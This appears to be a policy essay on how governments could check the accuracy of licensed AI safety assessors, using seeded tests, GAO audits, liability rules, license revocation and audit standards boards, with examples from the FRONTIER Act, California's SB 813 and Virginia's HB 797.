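An assessor that catches all 29 seeded models probably has a miss rate below 10%. The body shouldn't revoke a license over a single miss, because an assessor that misses only 2% of seeded models would still have a 44% chance of missing at least one in 29. It could instead investigate after three misses. That rule would flag an assessor with a 20% miss rate about 95% of the time, one with a 10% rate about 57% of the time, and one with a 2% rate only about 2% of the time.

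The hardest part is keeping the assessor from recognizing a seeded model. An assessor working inside a lab knows which model it came to test, and may try harder if it suspects a seeded one. The body could routinely hand over several unlabeled versions of a model, including the real one, and compare how much effort the assessor spends on each. This would multiply the cost of testing, so it makes most sense for short tests. The body should also avoid creating a new danger. A model that can break into a copy of a network needs tight security, and for biological risks the checker should use a harmless task of similar difficulty.

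Seeded tests can't show whether an assessor would stand up to a client or whether it judges a developer's management well. Those questions still need inspections and interviews.

### Auditing the public authority

A performance audit can examine the public authority as well as the private assessors. In 2010 Congress told the GAO to review the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years. The first report, in 2012, found that the SEC regularly examined some of FINRA's work but had paid little or no attention to its governance and executive pay. The SEC then widened its inspections. In 2018 the GAO found that the SEC's inspections of FINRA's governance generally followed SEC guidance. In 2021 the GAO was still urging the SEC to do more to measure whether its oversight was achieving its goals.

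The reviews helped close a real gap, but inspectors can follow their guidance perfectly and still miss serious problems. The GAO's reports don't show how many dishonest brokers FINRA failed to catch. A law on AI testing should direct the GAO to examine how many serious problems the testing body misses.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would have the GAO report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out of the market, and how independent they are of the AI industry. These reports would give Congress early warning of a shortage like Europe's, but the bill doesn't require the GAO to check whether the IVOs' conclusions were right. The first report would also probably come too early to judge their work. It would be due within a year of enactment, while the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and the largest developers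 would have a year after the first suitable license is issued to hire an IVO.

Congress could expand the GAO's task to cover the results of seeded tests and a comparison of past passes with later safety incidents. It should also give the GAO an explicit right to see IVOs' files, because the bill gives that right only to the Under Secretary and the Attorney General.

### Immunity for assessors

A lawsuit is the one check that injured people can start without an official's permission, and the FRONTIER Act would mostly remove it. If an assessed model caused a catastrophe, a licensed IVO would be immune from claims for the losses under federal and state law. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct.

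The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. An IVO would meet that definition only if it acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew that it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk so great that the harm was very likely to outweigh the benefit. An IVO that had followed the Under Secretary's rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct. If the IVO asked the court to dismiss the case, the victims couldn't demand its documents until the court had ruled, even though they might need them to show what the IVO intended.

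Suppose an IVO forgets to test whether a model can attack power grids, and the model then helps someone cause $20 billion in damage without hurting anybody. No one could sue the IVO. If people had died, their families' lawsuits would also fail, because forgetting a test is not willful misconduct.

The immunity covers only losses from a catastrophe. A developer that lost sales because of a mistaken adverse report might still be able to sue, unless its contract ruled that out. An IVO would then face more legal risk from being too strict than from being too lenient. The licensing rules create the opposite incentive, since an IVO can lose its license for a bad pass but not for a false alarm. These incentives won't necessarily balance, because a dispute with a client could arise in any year, while a catastrophe that exposes a bad pass may never happen.

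There is a good argument for some protection from liability. A catastrophe could lead to claims of more than $1 billion, which a nonprofit with a few dozen staff could neither pay nor easily insure against. With unlimited liability, few organizations would apply for a license, and those that did might write reports too cautious to be useful.

But a cap on liability would solve much of this problem without excusing carelessness. After the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, Germany raised the limit on what an auditor owes a listed client for ordinary negligence from €4 million to €16 million, and removed the limit for gross negligence. An AI statute could cap an IVO's liability for ordinary negligence at a multiple of its fee and require it to carry insurance for that amount. The insurer would have its own reason to check the IVO's methods. A fund paid for by developers could compensate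 victims for losses above the cap.

The bill also forbids an IVO to knowingly misrepresent anything important in a report, but the fines in that part of the bill apply only to developers. A dishonest IVO could lose its license and be prosecuted under the general law against lying to the federal government, but a fine would be easier to impose than either penalty.

California's legislature considered a different kind of protection, which would have helped developers defend against injury claims. Under the first AI version of SB 813, a developer could have defended itself by showing that a state-approved private body had certified its model, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The next version would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit is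 "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The enacted rule is better because developers would have paid well for an easily obtained certificate that could defeat a claim.

### Taking away a license

The U.S. House bill lists six findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's license, and each needs a check that could reveal it.

| Ground for revocation | Check most likely to reveal it |
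|---|---|
| The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate | Licensing review and seeded tests |
| It departs from the plan in a way that seriously weakens its work | Inspection of files |
| A change compromises its independence | Annual review of its owners, funding and staff |
| A model it verified has inadequate safeguards, and it hadn't identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix | Back-checks and incident reports |
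| Technology has made its methods obsolete | Seeded tests |
| It fails in its other duties | Inspection of files and complaints |

The inadequate-safeguards ground for revocation is too strict if the Under Secretary applies it literally. An assessor that missed only 2% of over-limit models would have about an even chance of missing at least one in 35. An official who knew this would be tempted to avoid looking for misses. It would be better to revoke for a high miss rate, or for a miss that came from ignoring the approved method.

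The Under Secretary's power to order repeat assessments would help reveal what the first assessments missed, but the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do them, so an IVO could end up checking its own finding. The bill also sets no minimum number of repeats. A charter should require a few every year, chosen partly at random and done by another assessor or by CAISI.

Critics can fairly object that no official will revoke an assessor's license when there are only two or three assessors. Two cases from accounting partly support this objection. The criminal case against Arthur Andersen in 2002 destroyed the firm and left four large accounting firms instead of five. Three years later, prosecutors had strong evidence that KPMG had sold illegal tax shelters. KPMG admitted wrongdoing and paid $456 million, but the government agreed not to pursue a conviction. Many observers thought the government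 feared losing another large firm.

The public authority should have penalties less severe than revocation that it can realistically use. It could bar an assessor from biological testing but let it continue with cyber tests, or make it repeat bad work at its own expense. It could also suspend the person who signed the report, since the bill already requires a lead assessor's signature. An earlier House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have let the licensing office suspend, revoke or "otherwise" discipline IVOs, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis for California legislators. The FRONTIER Act calls for rules on corrective action as well as revocation, but it doesn't list any intermediate penalties.

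The threat of revocation would also be more credible if someone else could take over the assessor's work. CAISI could keep enough testers to cover one assessor's clients for a few months. Each IVO could file a plan in advance for handing over its records and current assessments, and its contracts could let its staff move to the replacement. Even then, the public authority might hesitate to revoke. If it has found serious failures at an assessor for two years but imposed only minor penalties, it probably depends too much on that assessor.

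### California, Virginia and audit standards boards

California enacted SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1 and creates a voluntary system in which no developer has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how an AI auditor can qualify as an IVO and how it can lose that status. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

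CalMatters lists what the agency must consider before suspending or removing an IVO: breaches of standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence. Unlike the federal bill, the law does not specifically mention passing an unsafe model. California's approach is fairer to an assessor that did good work but was unlucky, but it could let a well-organized assessor with bad tests keep operating. The annual report that each IVO must send to the legislature covers its methods, funding and governance, but not its error rate. The agency could fix this without a new law by requiring IVOs to take part in seeded tests as a condition of approval.

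An earlier version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI audits. Its members would have included people from large and small businesses, an academic, a labor representative, and the head of the state accountancy board. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI, from healthcare to transportation. The Chamber also asked whether the commission would have to follow the normal rulemaking process, with public comment and court review.

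Business groups opposed AB 1405, arguing in part that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and had no common standards. The objection was fair, but opposing both the audits and a commission to write standards for them would solve neither problem. The enacted law replaced the commission with working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. On November 18, Governor Newsom published a roadmap for carrying out the state's new AI laws. Fathom (2026), which sponsored SB 813, said the roadmap reflected many of its recommendations.

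Virginia considered mandatory licenses for IVOs before deciding whether it wanted IVOs at all. As introduced, House Bill 797 would have had the state's information technology agency issue the licenses, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). Legislators turned the bill into a study. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, the Joint Commission on Technology and Science was to examine the risks, whether anyone can measure them, what other states do, and what a system would cost. The commission was to consider licensing only if it first recommended a framework for IVOs. Its report was due November 1, 2026.

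The order of the questions is sensible, but the state gave the study only $25,000, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). That is about a sixteenth of the computing cost of METR's Hugging Face investigation, so the money could pay for a review of existing research but hardly for new tests.

The choice of licensing agency also looks doubtful. In October a state watchdog reported that the information technology agency had unclear rules on AI and no guidance on assessing its risks (Mirshahi, 2026, *Virginia IT agency is 'falling short' in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*). The agency has about 350 staff, who mainly run and buy technology for the state, according to a briefing filed with the Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *Electronic Participation Policy* (2026). A state that licenses assessors without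 being able to judge their methods may give them credibility they haven't earned. Virginia learned of the weakness before issuing any licenses, which is a good reason to do a performance audit before licensing begins.

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that would keep updating both audit standards and audit methods. They argue that fixed standards could do harm as AI changes, because companies would keep passing audits that no longer detect the important risks. The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes could apply such a board's standards when it accredits auditors.

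A board of this kind should set the minimum sample sizes, the records that assessors must keep, and the pass mark for seeded tests. Specialist groups could draft the rules for each danger, which would answer the Chamber's complaint about expertise. Assessors and developers should be able to comment but not control the vote, because an assessor that sets its own pass mark will usually choose one it can meet. If the board's standards become legally binding, a public authority has to approve them.

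### Who audits the last auditor

Adding checkers raises the question of who checks them. In accounting, a company has an auditor, the PCAOB inspects the auditor, the SEC oversees the PCAOB, and Congress oversees the SEC. The KPMG case showed that someone at a higher level in this chain can help a firm cheat. The leak came to light after a person inside KPMG reported it, not because the SEC noticed it.

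Checking the assessors doesn't require an endless series of auditors, because a seeded test compares an assessor's answer with a known fact, not with another auditor's opinion. Someone still has to verify the seeded model, but any qualified team can do that by running it again. The body can also publish retired seeded tests, with the dangerous details removed, so outsiders can look for mistakes.

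Auditing bodies can also review one another. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviews federal agencies, and teams from other countries' national audit offices periodically review the GAO. An AI testing body and a foreign institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could check each other's work, as long as each could publish its disagreements with the other.

Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of dangerous models will together miss 1%, but two checks that use the same flawed test may still miss the full 10% and leave the public more confident in the wrong answer. A drafter with money for one more check should fund a different method rather than another reviewer of the same files.
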